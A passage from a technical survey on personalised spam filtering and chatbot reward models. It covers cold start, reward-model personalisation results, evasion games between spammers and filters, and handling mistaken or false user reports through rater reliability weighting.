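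The highest-scoring features are often redundant because they come from near-identical copies of the same spam. One of their methods picks the highest-scoring string in each message and keeps the strings picked most often as features. A thousand copies of one advertisement then add to the count for one string instead of filling the feature list with fragments of the same text.

Small filters tolerated labelling mistakes well. Sculley and Cormack collected labels from ordinary people, whose error rates on the three test collections were 4%, 5% and 16%. The best small filters trained on these labels beat a support vector machine (a standard classifier) that used every feature on two of these collections. A filter with 64 features has little capacity to memorise individual mistakes. When the researchers added the score of a general filter, SpamAssassin, as an input, the best combinations matched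 or beat both full-size filters on the same two collections.

These results show that a small filter can adapt to the kind of mail that arrives, but they provide little evidence about personal taste. Each collection mixed mail to several recipients and used a single set of correct labels, so the tests could not account for one person wanting a newsletter that another considered spam. The filters also learned from at least 3,067 labelled messages, far more than most people would supply.

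### Cold start

A user who has given too little feedback for a personal model is in a cold start. For such a user, the personal threshold falls back on the pooled estimate, and the hashing filter relies mainly on its shared weights. Cormack and Mojdeh trained a personal filter without any labels from the user, using a general filter's classifications in their place.

A personal filter trained on a general filter's labels can become more accurate than the general filter if the general filter's mistakes look random to the personal filter. Suppose the general filter recognises spam by comparing messages with a database of reported ones, and misses a message because nobody has reported it yet. The personal filter uses the words in messages instead. It was trained on many similar messages labelled "spam", so it learns to block them despite the occasional wrong label.

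On a public collection of 123,100 messages, the general filter missed 6.64% of spam. The best personal filter trained on the general filter's classifications missed 0.29% while losing legitimate mail at the same rate, and averaging its output with the general filter's reduced this to 0.25%. The learning method mattered a great deal. A personal filter that used logistic regression missed 5.98%, because it had largely learned to copy the general filter's mistakes.

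Personal filters trained with SpamAssassin as the teacher did worse than SpamAssassin when used alone. SpamAssassin relies partly on patterns in the text, and a filter that reads the text can easily reproduce these, along with the mistakes they cause. Combining the personal filters with SpamAssassin still cut missed spam from 16.7% to 9.1%.

This solves only part of the cold-start problem. A filter trained on general verdicts can learn what one user's mail looks like, but it can't learn that the user wants a newsletter the general filter always blocks unless the user expresses that preference somehow.

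### Personalised reward models

Chatbot developers have adopted the same split between shared and personal parts. Their personalised reward models usually start from a pretrained model that turns a question and answer into a long list of numbers, e, describing the answer. The methods differ in how they turn e into a score for user u.

In variational preference learning, or VPL, a neural network condenses the user's past choices into a vector z_u, and a second network computes the score from the answer and that vector:

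r_u = R(e, z_u)

A new user needs no retraining, because the first network can read the new choices and produce a vector at once.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, instead train a small number K of shared reward functions and mix them in different proportions for each user:

r_u = w_u1 × R_1(e) + … + w_uK × R_K(e)

One function might come to reward detail and another brevity, although nobody labels the functions. Each user's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For a new user, the developers keep the functions fixed and fit only the weights, which takes few examples. A related method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) allows weights of any sign.

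A third method, PAL, describes a population by a few prototype users. Each real user is a blend of prototypes, with an ideal point in the same space as the answers, and the score depends on how far an answer lies from that point:

distance = ‖f(e) − f(w_u1 × q_1 + … + w_uK × q_K)‖²

Here q_1 to q_K are the prototypes and f is a learned transformation. If each user's weight falls entirely on a single prototype, the prototypes divide users into separate groups.

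Bose and colleagues compared the three methods with a pooled Bradley-Terry model on three collections, PersonalLLM, Reddit and PRISM. The users are simulated in PersonalLLM and real in the other two. The table covers only new users and gives the share of their unseen comparisons in which each model scored the chosen answer higher.

| Method | PersonalLLM, 9 examples per new user | Reddit summaries, 50 examples | PRISM, about 4 examples |
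|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.4% | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 62.1% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 64.9% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM column covers the most varied simulated population, and the Reddit column covers models trained on 100 comparisons from each known user. VPL and PAL clearly beat the pooled model only on the Reddit data, which came from just 40 workers. LoRe seemed to gain ten points on PRISM from about four comparisons per person, which would have nearly solved the cold-start problem.

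That result has not held up. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its brackets. With this and another fault fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers said the bug had affected the published figures, but do not give the size of the effect in each test.

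### Whether the personal part predicts anything

Eldagla and colleagues then separated the shared and personal parts explicitly. In their model, the weights for user u are

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u belongs to the user, much as in Yahoo's spam filter. Setting every δ_u to zero turns it into a pooled model, so comparing accuracy before and after shows what personalisation contributes.

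The model was fitted to 200 English-language users from Community Alignment, a collection of chatbot comparisons from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. It predicted about 67% of unseen choices correctly, against 64% for the pretrained model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from the shared part. Even users with more than 200 comparisons did not benefit from the personal parts. For new users, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, and fitting it to 50 did no better than using the shared part alone. The personal parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

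A method that could not detect personal preferences would produce the same result, so the researchers also tested theirs on 60 artificial users with known and often opposite tastes. A single shared model predicted 52% of these users' choices, and the personal models predicted 91%. The method can therefore detect strong personal preferences, but it could still have missed weaker ones, or ones that the pretrained model's description of an answer does not capture.

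This finding is compatible with the disagreement Zhang and colleagues documented among chatbot raters, because people who disagree may still choose too inconsistently for a model to predict their next choice. Users' choices may be easier to predict in spam filtering, because people judge mail from senders they already know and often receive the same newsletter every week.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports accuracies between roughly 51% and 59% for PLUS, a method that gives the reward model a written summary of the user's preferences. Guessing would score 50%. These tests used small language models and constructed users. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models recognise answers that suit a particular person, one general reward model scored between 66% and 75%, while a Bradley-Terry model fine-tuned for the task scored between 58% and 61%. Beating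 a weak pooled model is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned individual users' preferences. Developers can check more directly by removing the personal part of the method, or swapping it between users, and seeing whether accuracy drops.

### Learning from a few examples in context

Language models can often pick up a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, applied this to new raters. Their model reads M past choices and predicts the next one with

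P(A preferred to B) = σ((1/M) × Σ z_j × φ_j · Uφ)

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. For each past comparison j, φ_j is the difference between the two answers' features, and z_j is 1 or −1 according to which answer the person chose. The φ without a subscript describes the new pair. Training sets the matrix U, which determines how similar two comparisons are. Each past choice then acts as a vote on the new one, with more weight if the comparisons are alike.

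Sun and colleagues prove that this model can mispredict some people's choices even with unlimited examples. They attribute the failure to binary choices, which show which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. But their proof covers only a simple model that reads the examples through one fixed linear formula. Under the Bradley-Terry assumptions, ordinary logistic regression fitted to enough varied choices by one person would recover that person's preferences, because strong preferences produce more consistent choices than weak ones.

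Information about how strongly people prefer an option is still valuable when there are only a few examples. Sun and colleagues use response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice (counted as 1 or −1) divided by the average response time is proportional to the difference in value between the two options.

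They tested the idea on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, holding some participants back as a new type of user. With 4, 8 and 16 examples, a small language model predicted the new users' choices 58%, 63% and 63% of the time from choices alone. Adding response times raised this to 61%, 67% and 71%. The study did not compare these results with those of a pooled model. Choosing a food also takes far less reading than comparing two long answers, where a slow response may only mean that the text was long.

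Some models divide the work among several experts without personalising anything. In Yuan, Wang and colleagues' *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns from people's judgements of simulated robots' movements, four expert networks each score a movement g, and a further network decides how much each expert counts:

r(g) = a_1(g) × r_1(g) + … + a_4(g) × r_4(g)

The weights a depend on the movement and not on the rater, so everyone gets the same score, but this design can still help a pooled model cope with conflicting labels. Yuan and colleagues report the best average results in all three of their groups of tasks, though not on every task.

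### Allow lists, block lists and written instructions

Users can also state their preferences directly. A mail user can list senders to allow or block, and a chatbot user can write a standing instruction such as "keep answers short". An entry on an allow list works from the first day, while a learned filter might need the user to rescue many messages from spam before it has the same effect.

Services that offer lists still need learned filters. Chang and colleagues observed in 2008 that most webmail services already offered lists, but gray mail was still a problem. Many users never fill in a list, and a list doesn't help with a sender's first message. The researchers suggested that services might infer list entries from users' behaviour, but did not say how much evidence that would take.

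A user's rule works like a personal weight so large that no combination of words can outweigh it. The simplest way to combine rules with a learned score is to apply the rules first and use the score for everything they don't cover. An allow rule should apply only after the service has verified the sender, since anyone can type a bank's address into the "From" line of a message.

The operator should also keep users' rules out of the shared model's training data. If an allow-list entry counted as a "not spam" label, a spammer could mislead the shared model by adding his address to the lists of a thousand accounts. And if a user says nothing about mail that a rule blocked, that isn't evidence that the shared filter was right about it.

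A chatbot service usually adds the user's written instruction to the text that the model reads before each question. This supplies some of the hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, so a pooled model doesn't need a separate reward model to satisfy a user who wants short answers. That user may still act against the instruction, for instance by repeatedly choosing the longer of two answers. Following the instruction is the safer default because the user can see and change it, whereas a learned preference is usually invisible.

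Users' rules rarely conflict when each person has a separate inbox, because the service can block a publisher for one person and allow it for another. Conflicts arise when one output serves several people, as in a shared mailbox or a group conversation with a chatbot. Personalisation cannot resolve these conflicts, so either someone must have authority over the shared space or the operator must fall back on a pooled rule such as majority vote.

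Providers also prevent users from turning off some protections. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, its business mail service quarantined malware and messages it confidently identified as phishing, even if the recipient had marked the sender as safe. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, ranked the company's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Users could change the tone or length of answers but not lift the company's prohibitions.

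The case for such limits is strongest when a user's choice would harm other people, as when malware on one computer spreads to everyone in its owner's address book. It is also strong for phishing, because the people most likely to put a phisher on their allow list are those the phisher has fooled. But the limits also stop recipients from using their own rules to correct the provider when it wrongly classifies an honest sender as dangerous.

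## Senders who change their messages to pass the filter

A spam filter learns from mail that has already arrived. A spammer whose messages are blocked will change the next ones, so the filter soon faces mail unlike its training data. This is called evasion. Padding or rewording an advertisement tends to make it less effective, so researchers model evasion as a game in which the sender weighs that loss against the benefit of getting the message delivered.

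Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores 4 or more, and a spam message scores 5. Each harmless word the sender adds lowers the score by 1 and his utility by 1, and delivery raises his utility by 2.5. One added word brings the score to 4, which the filter still blocks. Two words bring it to 3, so the message arrives and the sender's utility is 0.5 higher than if he had added none.

The operator can stop this by lowering the threshold to 3. The sender would now need three words, which cost more than delivery is worth, so he gives up. But the new threshold also blocks an honest newsletter that scores 3.5, whose sender does not adapt.

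Because this sender can change up to two words, a threshold of 4 stops only spam that originally scored 6 or more. An operator who relies on the threshold alone has to set it below the lowest score he wants to stop, by as much as senders can reduce their scores.

### Anticipating the disguise

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) looked for a defence that does not penalise every borderline message. In their three-move game, the operator first trains an ordinary filter on unaltered mail. The sender, who knows that filter completely, then alters his spam to pass it. Finally, the operator switches to a filter that takes those alterations into account.

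For a spam message x, let x* be the cheapest altered version that the first filter delivers, W(x, x*) the cost of the alteration and ΔU the sender's gain from delivery. His rule is

send x* if the filter blocks x and W(x, x*) < ΔU; otherwise send x unchanged

The operator can run the same calculation backwards. When a message y arrives, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the sender would have turned into y:

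P(y arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the sender would send as y

In the example above, such a filter could keep its threshold at 4 and still block a message that scores 3 and contains the usual padding words, since disguised spam looks like that. It could also deliver a newsletter that scores 3.5 and contains none of those words.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 good messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated sender could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the number of errors when the researchers treated blocking a good message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

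| Sender's method | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, new filter | Good mail blocked, ordinary filter | Good mail blocked, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – | 2 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

When spammers added words to their messages, all of their spam got past the ordinary filter. The new filter undid nearly all the damage and also blocked less legitimate mail. This is because once spammers disguise almost everything they send, a message that looks a little like spam but has no added words is more likely to be legitimate.

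These results are a best case for the operator. The researchers gave the new filter the sender's exact costs and methods, and the sender chose his changes as if the old filter were still running. A sender who knew about the new filter would have chosen differently.

### How many test messages a sender needs

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the sender knows the filter's weights, which real senders rarely do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a sender can find out by experiment. In their model the operator fixes the filter, the sender mails test messages to an account behind it and sees which ones arrive, and then he chooses what to send. He wants the cheapest message that passes:

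minimal cost = min a(x), over all messages x that the filter delivers

a(x) = Σ a_i × |x_i − x_i^ideal|

Here x^ideal is the message the sender would send if there were no filter, and a_i measures how undesirable it is for him to change feature i, such as whether a particular word appears.

A sender can provably get past a linear filter fairly quickly. If each feature records whether a word is present, and all changes count equally, he can find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages he needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, so the search stays manageable where an exhaustive one would not. If the features are continuous quantities, he can get as close to the minimum change as he likes. He does not need to reconstruct the filter. With word-presence features, even determining whether a particular word ever affects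 the verdict can be computationally intractable, but he does not need to know this to find a passing message that requires few changes.

Lowd and Meek then simulated the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, which estimates each word's weight separately, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which is equivalent to logistic regression.

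| Words available to the sender | Median tests, naive Bayes | Median tests, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In more than half the runs, the cost of the sender's message was at most 17% above the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above. These figures exclude the runs in which the simulated sender never got started, which were about 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

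A mail service could presumably notice an account that receives 9,000 test messages. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected a sender with some knowledge of email to need far fewer tests. A spammer may also be content with any message that gets through the filter and makes a profit. Keeping the weights secret slows evasion, but the simulation gives little reason to expect that it would prevent it.

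### Filters that commit first

An operator who expects senders to learn everything about the filter can choose its weights with their response in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: one player commits to a move, and the other sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, wrote the operator's problem as

w* = argmin_w max_{D in R(w)} C(w, D)

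The operator chooses weights w, R(w) is the set of the sender's best responses to them, and C is the filter's loss on the altered mail D. The maximum matters only when the sender has several equally good responses, and the operator then prepares for the most harmful one. The sender's loss rises with the scores the filter gives his messages and with the square of how far he changes them.

Brückner and Scheffer tested filters on four collections of mail, some of which covered several years. They trained each filter on 400 of the oldest messages in a collection and tested it on mail that arrived later. Their best version, which modelled the sender's loss with a logistic curve, did significantly better than a support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It did better than logistic regression in 57 comparisons and worse in 5.

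This test is more convincing than Dalvi and colleagues' test because it used real later mail instead of simulated disguises. It is also harder to interpret, because mail changes over the years for reasons other than evasion, and a filter that is robust to change in general would also do well. The advantage was small on a collection that covered only a few months, and on the mail-service collection it shrank as the researchers added training data.

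Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, kept the same order of moves but asked what an operator can guarantee. A player called Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 to what it accepts and −1 to what it rejects. A player called Contestant starts with an input x and may change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's best response is

Δ(x) = argmax_y [f(y) − c(x, y)]

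and Jury's payoff is the probability of reaching the correct verdict h on the original input:

P(h(x) = f(Δ(x)))

Acceptance raises Contestant's payoff from −1 to 1, so he will pay anything less than 2 for it.

The main result covers "separable" costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

This fits a spammer whose message loses some of its value to him when he removes, say, a link to his shop. The lost value is the cost of the change. For such costs Jury needs only a single threshold s on c₂. Everyone who starts above s − 2 will make the change and get in, so Jury counts the errors this would cause on labelled examples for each candidate threshold and picks the threshold with the fewest. Hardt and colleagues prove that with a moderate number of examples the result comes as close as Jury likes to the best possible. For general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier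 is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

The researchers tested the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It outperformed a support vector machine even when senders changed their reviews little and the researchers had partly misjudged the cost of changing each feature. But the researchers simulated the senders' changes and set the costs by hand, using values they describe as rather arbitrary.

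### Whether honest senders adapt

In the game that Hardt and colleagues describe, honest people also respond to the classifier. The sender of the newsletter that scores 3.5 would spend 1 unit of effort to add one harmless word, which would lower the score to 2.5 and get it past the threshold of 3. The filter would then have no recorded mistakes, but only because an honest sender had made an extra effort. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which fully qualified people have to make an extra effort only because others might game the test.

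Dalvi and colleagues assume that legitimate senders never change their messages. Brückner and Scheffer think this is true of most legitimate senders, but perhaps not of newsletter senders, who have to avoid triggering filters. When they put only a small penalty on changes in their model, it predicted that senders would add about 15 words and delete about 18 per spam message on average, and between one and two of each per good message.

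The harm done by a strict threshold therefore depends on who the honest senders are. A company with a marketing department can find out why its newsletter was filtered out and reword it, but a village choir probably can't, and may never learn that its members stopped receiving its mail.

Each of these games also assumes that every message has one correct verdict, so their formulas don't apply to gray mail until the operator decides whose verdict to use.

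### Preparing for the worst case

Worst-case training requires no knowledge of what the sender wants. The operator assumes that someone will change every training message, within a fixed limit, in whichever way hurts the filter most:

min_w Σ max_{x′ near x} loss(w, x′, label of x)

Worst-case training should produce a filter that holds up against any sender who stays within the limit. The drawback is that it also guards against changes nobody would make, such as disguising good mail as spam. Real spammers want their mail delivered, and most have no interest in causing errors for any other reason.

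Suppose a newsletter scores 2.5, a spam message scores 5, and each could move by two points. A threshold of 3 classifies both correctly, because the newsletter stays at 2.5 and the spammer can only get down to 3, which is still blocked. Under the worst-case assumption, the newsletter might rise to 4.5 and the spam might fall to 3, so no threshold classifies both correctly.

In Brückner and Scheffer's experiments, a worst-case filter beat the support vector machine by 50 comparisons to 8 and logistic regression by 29 to 0, but lost to the logistic version of their own filter by 48 to 9. An operator who has a fair idea of what senders want seems to do better by using that idea. If the operator has no such idea, the worst-case filter is still better than ignoring the sender.

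### Retraining on fresh reports

Most operators wait for users to report the spam that got through and then retrain the filter, rather than solving a game. In the opening example, recipients report the padded messages, and the retrained filter treats the padding words as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. Suppose each word now lowers the score by only 0.5 and the threshold is unchanged. Two words lower the spam's score to 4, which the filter blocks, and a third would cost the sender more than delivery is worth, so the campaign stops.

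The filter can still block legitimate mail. If the newsletter that scores 3.5 contains one of those words, its score rises to 4 and it is blocked.

Retraining also comes late, because someone has to receive, recognise and report the spam before the operator can train and install a new filter. If the operator retrains the filter daily, a campaign that finishes within hours may be over before the filter changes. The operator can shorten the delay by acting on fewer reports, but false reports can then mislead the filter more easily.

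A sender can respond to the new filter too. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which both sides kept adapting, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. The sender padded his spam with the words that looked most innocent, and retraining made the filter treat those words as signs of spam. He switched to other words until the first set looked innocent again, then went back to it. The filter that anticipated his changes did better than an ordinary one in every round, but it did not end the cycle.

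Lowd and Meek left open whether what a sender learns about the current filter will help against a later one. In this simulation, it helped two rounds later. An operator could presumably break this particular cycle by keeping old spam in the training data, so that the filter still treats words as signs of spam after spammers stop using them.

### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied the general case, in which a model changes the data that it will later have to predict. They write D(θ) for the data that result when an operator uses a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining fits the best model to the data that the previous model produced:

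θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z ~ D(θ_t)} [loss(Z; θ)]

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. For a spam filter, this means senders have finished adapting to the filter and the filter fits the mail they now send.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which retraining is certain to reach such a point:

ε < γ / β

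ε measures how far the data move when the model changes a little, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the condition holds, retraining converges to a single stable point, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Otherwise, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to.

Spammers make ε large because a tiny change in the filter can cause a large change in their mail. In the opening example, lowering the threshold from 3.1 to 3 makes padding unprofitable, so the sender stops padding and his message jumps from 3 to 5. Across thousands of senders with different costs, the jumps would partly average out, so the condition could hold for a large service even though it fails for one spammer. The operator can also penalise large weights, which increases γ and makes each new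 filter differ less from the last, but also makes the filter somewhat less accurate on current mail.

A stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a forecast that influences the event it predicts. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the forecast is ½ + θX, and the event happens with probability ½ + μX + εθX. If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining from θ = 0.2 gives 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. The average squared error is lowest when θ is about 0.33, because a forecast further from ½ makes the event more predictable. Retraining never reaches that value because each round fits the model to the existing data without accounting for how the model changes them.

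Games in which the filter commits first take that effect into account, so a committed filter can in principle beat one retrained until it is stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two filters are close to each other when the loss curves sharply enough and the data respond smoothly, but spammers may not respond smoothly.

### Whether personal filters are harder to evade

A test account reveals the verdicts of only one filter, so evasion should be harder when each recipient has a different one. Suppose a third of recipients have a threshold of 3, a third 4 and a third 5, and the spammer from the opening example sends them all the same message without knowing who has which threshold. Adding two words would get the message to two thirds of them, for an average gain of 1.67 at a cost of 2. No other number of added words would be profitable either, although two were profitable when everyone's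 threshold was 4. But if the most lenient third had a threshold of 5.5, his spam would reach them unchanged.

The protection is weaker if the personal filters have much in common. In Yahoo's hashing method, an account that has never reported anything reveals mostly the shared weights, which also largely determine how mail is filtered for other users who seldom report it. With Hotmail's personal thresholds, every user has the same word weights, so a spammer who learns them from one account knows which changes will help with all the others.

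When each filter is trained on one person's few reports, studying one reveals little about the others, but Attenberg and colleagues found that such filters perform badly. Brückner and Scheffer found that anticipating the sender helped most when there were few training messages, which suggests that ordinary filters are most vulnerable to changing mail when they have little data.

This evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments tested an adapting sender against a population of personal filters. The theoretical game in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) comes closer, since people must estimate a secret classifier from samples, but they all face the same one. On balance, a filter with a well-trained shared part and personal adjustments looks safer than either a uniform filter or thousands of separate filters trained on little data, because the sender has no single target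 and inactive users aren't left with a weak filter.

### When rewriting becomes cheap

Language models can reword a message many times while keeping its meaning, which lowers the sender's costs in these games. If each one-point change in the opening example cost 0.5 instead of 1, the sender could profitably make four changes instead of two. The operator would then have to lower the threshold to 1 to stop him, and far more honest mail would score above it.

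Of the older experiments, the synonym test by Dalvi and colleagues is the closest to a sender rewriting spam with a language model. Their improved filter also recovered least in that test, missing 164 of 481 spam messages, compared with 93 when the sender added words. A language model can rephrase whole sentences, which gives it many more options than a list of synonyms. The experiments used mail from long before such models existed, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current filters cope with machine-written spam. A fair test would compare the same spam before and after rewriting, with the share of good mail blocked held fixed, and repeat the comparison after the operator had retrained the filter on the rewritten messages.

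Changing some features of a message still hurts the sender, however well a model writes. Hardt and colleagues assigned a high cost to removing links, phone numbers and other contact details from spam, because the sender loses business without them, and a low cost to changing the number of words. A filter that relies on what the message asks the recipient to do, or on where its links lead, is harder to evade by rewording than one that relies on vocabulary. Penalising text for sounding machine-written would be a poor substitute, since honest senders use the same models to write their newsletters.

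## Mistaken and false reports, and weighting raters by reliability

A spam filter that learns from users' reports has to handle wrong reports as well as reworded spam. Reports can be wrong because users make mistakes or because someone lies. The usual response is to estimate how reliable each rater is and give more weight to reports from reliable raters. This works fairly well against carelessness, but a patient attacker can report accurately until he is trusted and then lie, and an honest user with unusual tastes may never be counted as reliable.

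### How filters cope with honest mistakes

The developers of SpamAssassin avoid the problem by refusing users' reports. SpamAssassin's *Cleaning a Mail Corpus* requires recipients to sort their own mail by hand before the project will use it. It rules out mail that an internet provider's customers have marked as spam, because some people press the spam button instead of unsubscribing from a newsletter. A large mail service can hardly refuse such reports when its users' clicks are the quickest source of new labels.

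*Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) tested how mistaken labels affect leading spam filters, including recent winners of NIST's TREC evaluations. Filters had been nearly perfect in those evaluations, where the labels were correct, but mistaken labels made them worse and could make them fail completely.

Some of the filters that do best with correct labels are also the most easily harmed by wrong ones. Suppose a filter using logistic regression gives a spam message a 99% chance of being spam. A correct report changes each weight by 0.01 × δ, where δ is the learning rate, while a report that mistakenly marks the message as legitimate changes it by 0.99 × δ in the other direction. One mistake therefore undoes about 99 correct reports of similar messages. Cormack and Mojdeh note that logistic regression and support vector machines perform very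 poorly on unreliable labels unless the operator changes their settings. In their experiment they cut δ from 0.004 to 0.0005. A smaller δ makes each weight reflect the average of many labels instead of the last few. Naive Bayes is a somewhat weaker method, but it is hardly affected when 5% of labels are wrong.

Sculley and Cormack tried several remedies, which worked well on labels the researchers had flipped at random but less well on real people's mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) reported in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the remedies helped with human errors too, but the filters stayed far worse than ones trained on correct labels. A support vector machine with a stronger penalty on large weights did well on random errors and only moderately on human ones. Even so, when Cormack and Kołcz ranked 17 filters on mail that volunteers had labelled, a support vector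 machine with such a penalty came first, and the same machine with its usual setting came last.

### Why human mistakes are harder than random ones

The volunteers' labels came from SpamOrHam, a website described in Virus Bulletin (2006). Visitors saw messages drawn at random from a public collection of 92,189 and voted on whether each was spam. The collection already had careful official labels, so researchers could count the visitors' mistakes.

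Cormack and Kołcz took 80,476 messages with at least two votes and picked two votes for each at random. By their counts for one of the two resulting sets of votes, visitors marked 10.5% of the good messages as spam, but only 4.2% of the spam as good. Both votes were wrong for 1,467 messages, compared with about 458 expected if people's mistakes were independent. Some of the 1,467 may be gray mail or have wrong official labels, but much of the excess probably comes from messages that mislead most people who see them.

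Kolcz and Cormack found that how often people mislabel mail can depend strongly on its content. Suppose people wrongly report 50 of 1,000 good messages as spam, an error rate of 5%. If the mistakes fall at random, about 95% of the labels are right for every kind of good mail, and the filter can average the mistakes away. If all 50 fall on the 60 messages from airlines, 83% of airline mail has the wrong label, and the filter learns to block it.

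Kolcz and Cormack also found that messages whose labels conflict with a filter's confident prediction tend to be ones that people are likely to mislabel. An operator can use these conflicts to find probable mistakes. Treating genres of mail separately also helped, and gave better results than any previously published on two standard collections.

Deleting every label that a filter confidently rejects would be risky, however, because some of those labels come from people who want gray mail.

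Wrong labels also make filters hard to compare. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that if 6% of the labels in a test are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have a rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. A filter with twice the true error rate will appear to have a rate between 5% and 7%, so the worse filter may appear better. They reduced the problem by combining the classifications of many filters and using the result in place of the original labels.

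### Weighting raters by how often they are right

An operator can also look for unreliable raters instead of suspicious labels. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979 as a way to combine doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients.

Suppose for now that the operator knows how often each rater is right, that raters make mistakes independently, and that a message is as likely to be spam as not. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says the message is wanted. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say it is spam. If a is a rater's accuracy, a vote for "spam" multiplies the odds of spam by a / (1 − a), and a vote for "wanted" divides them by the same amount:

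odds of spam = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25 × 1/9 = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 mean a 20% chance of spam, so the message is probably wanted even though most raters marked it as spam. Outvoting the rater with 90% accuracy would take six raters with 60% accuracy.

In practice the operator has to estimate each rater's accuracy, for example with Dawid and Skene's method. It can start from the majority's verdict on each message and calculate how often each rater matches those verdicts. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The full method estimates separate error rates for spam and good mail, so a rater who reports everything as spam gets no credit for being right about the spam.

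No answer key is necessary, because accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If two raters with accuracies a and b make independent mistakes, and spam and good mail are equally hard to judge, then

2 × (share of messages on which they agree) − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

In the example, the best rater would agree with each of the others on 58% of messages, and the other two would agree with each other on 52%. The operator can work out accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% from those three figures, but accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same figures. The operator cannot tell from agreement alone whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong, and so has to assume that most of them are better than chance.

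The assumption that raters make mistakes independently matters just as much. People who are fooled by the same disguise agree with each other, and the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. If one person runs both of the 60% accounts and always votes the same way with them, the two votes should count as one, and the correct odds of spam are about 0.17. With enough such accounts, that person can outvote the accurate rater without adding any new information.

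### Honest raters who look unreliable

Dawid and Skene assumed that each case has one true answer, so their method treats a difference in taste as a mistake when applied to gray mail.

Suppose the ten recipients of the newsletter each label 20 messages. Ten of the messages are obvious, and everyone labels them correctly. The other ten are newsletters that six people consider spam and four want. The six match the majority every time, while the four match it on only 10 of the 20 messages. If the operator keeps a single accuracy figure per rater, the four get 50%, the same as a coin toss, so their votes get no weight, even on the obvious spam they always recognise.

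The result can be worse than a simple majority vote. If all four of them but only one of the six have labelled a later newsletter, most of the people who labelled it want it, but the weighted vote blocks it. If 15 of the original 20 messages had been newsletters, the four would have scored 25% and their votes would count in reverse. Rescuing a newsletter would then make the filter more likely to block it.

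Estimating each rater's error rates separately for spam and good mail would partly fix this problem, because the four raters are never wrong when they call something spam. Showing raters some messages twice would also help, because a careless rater will contradict herself, while one with unusual taste will mostly repeat her answers. The operator can then send the rater with unusual taste to a personal model instead of ignoring her, although an attacker can also repeat his answers and so look like her.

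### Spam reporters who earn trust

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a reputation system designed for a large email provider. In the researchers' sample, the provider's users sent about 1.5 million spam reports a day, along with 30,000 reports that a message was not spam. The system was meant to recognise a new spam campaign from the first few reports, before the campaign had reached most of its targets.

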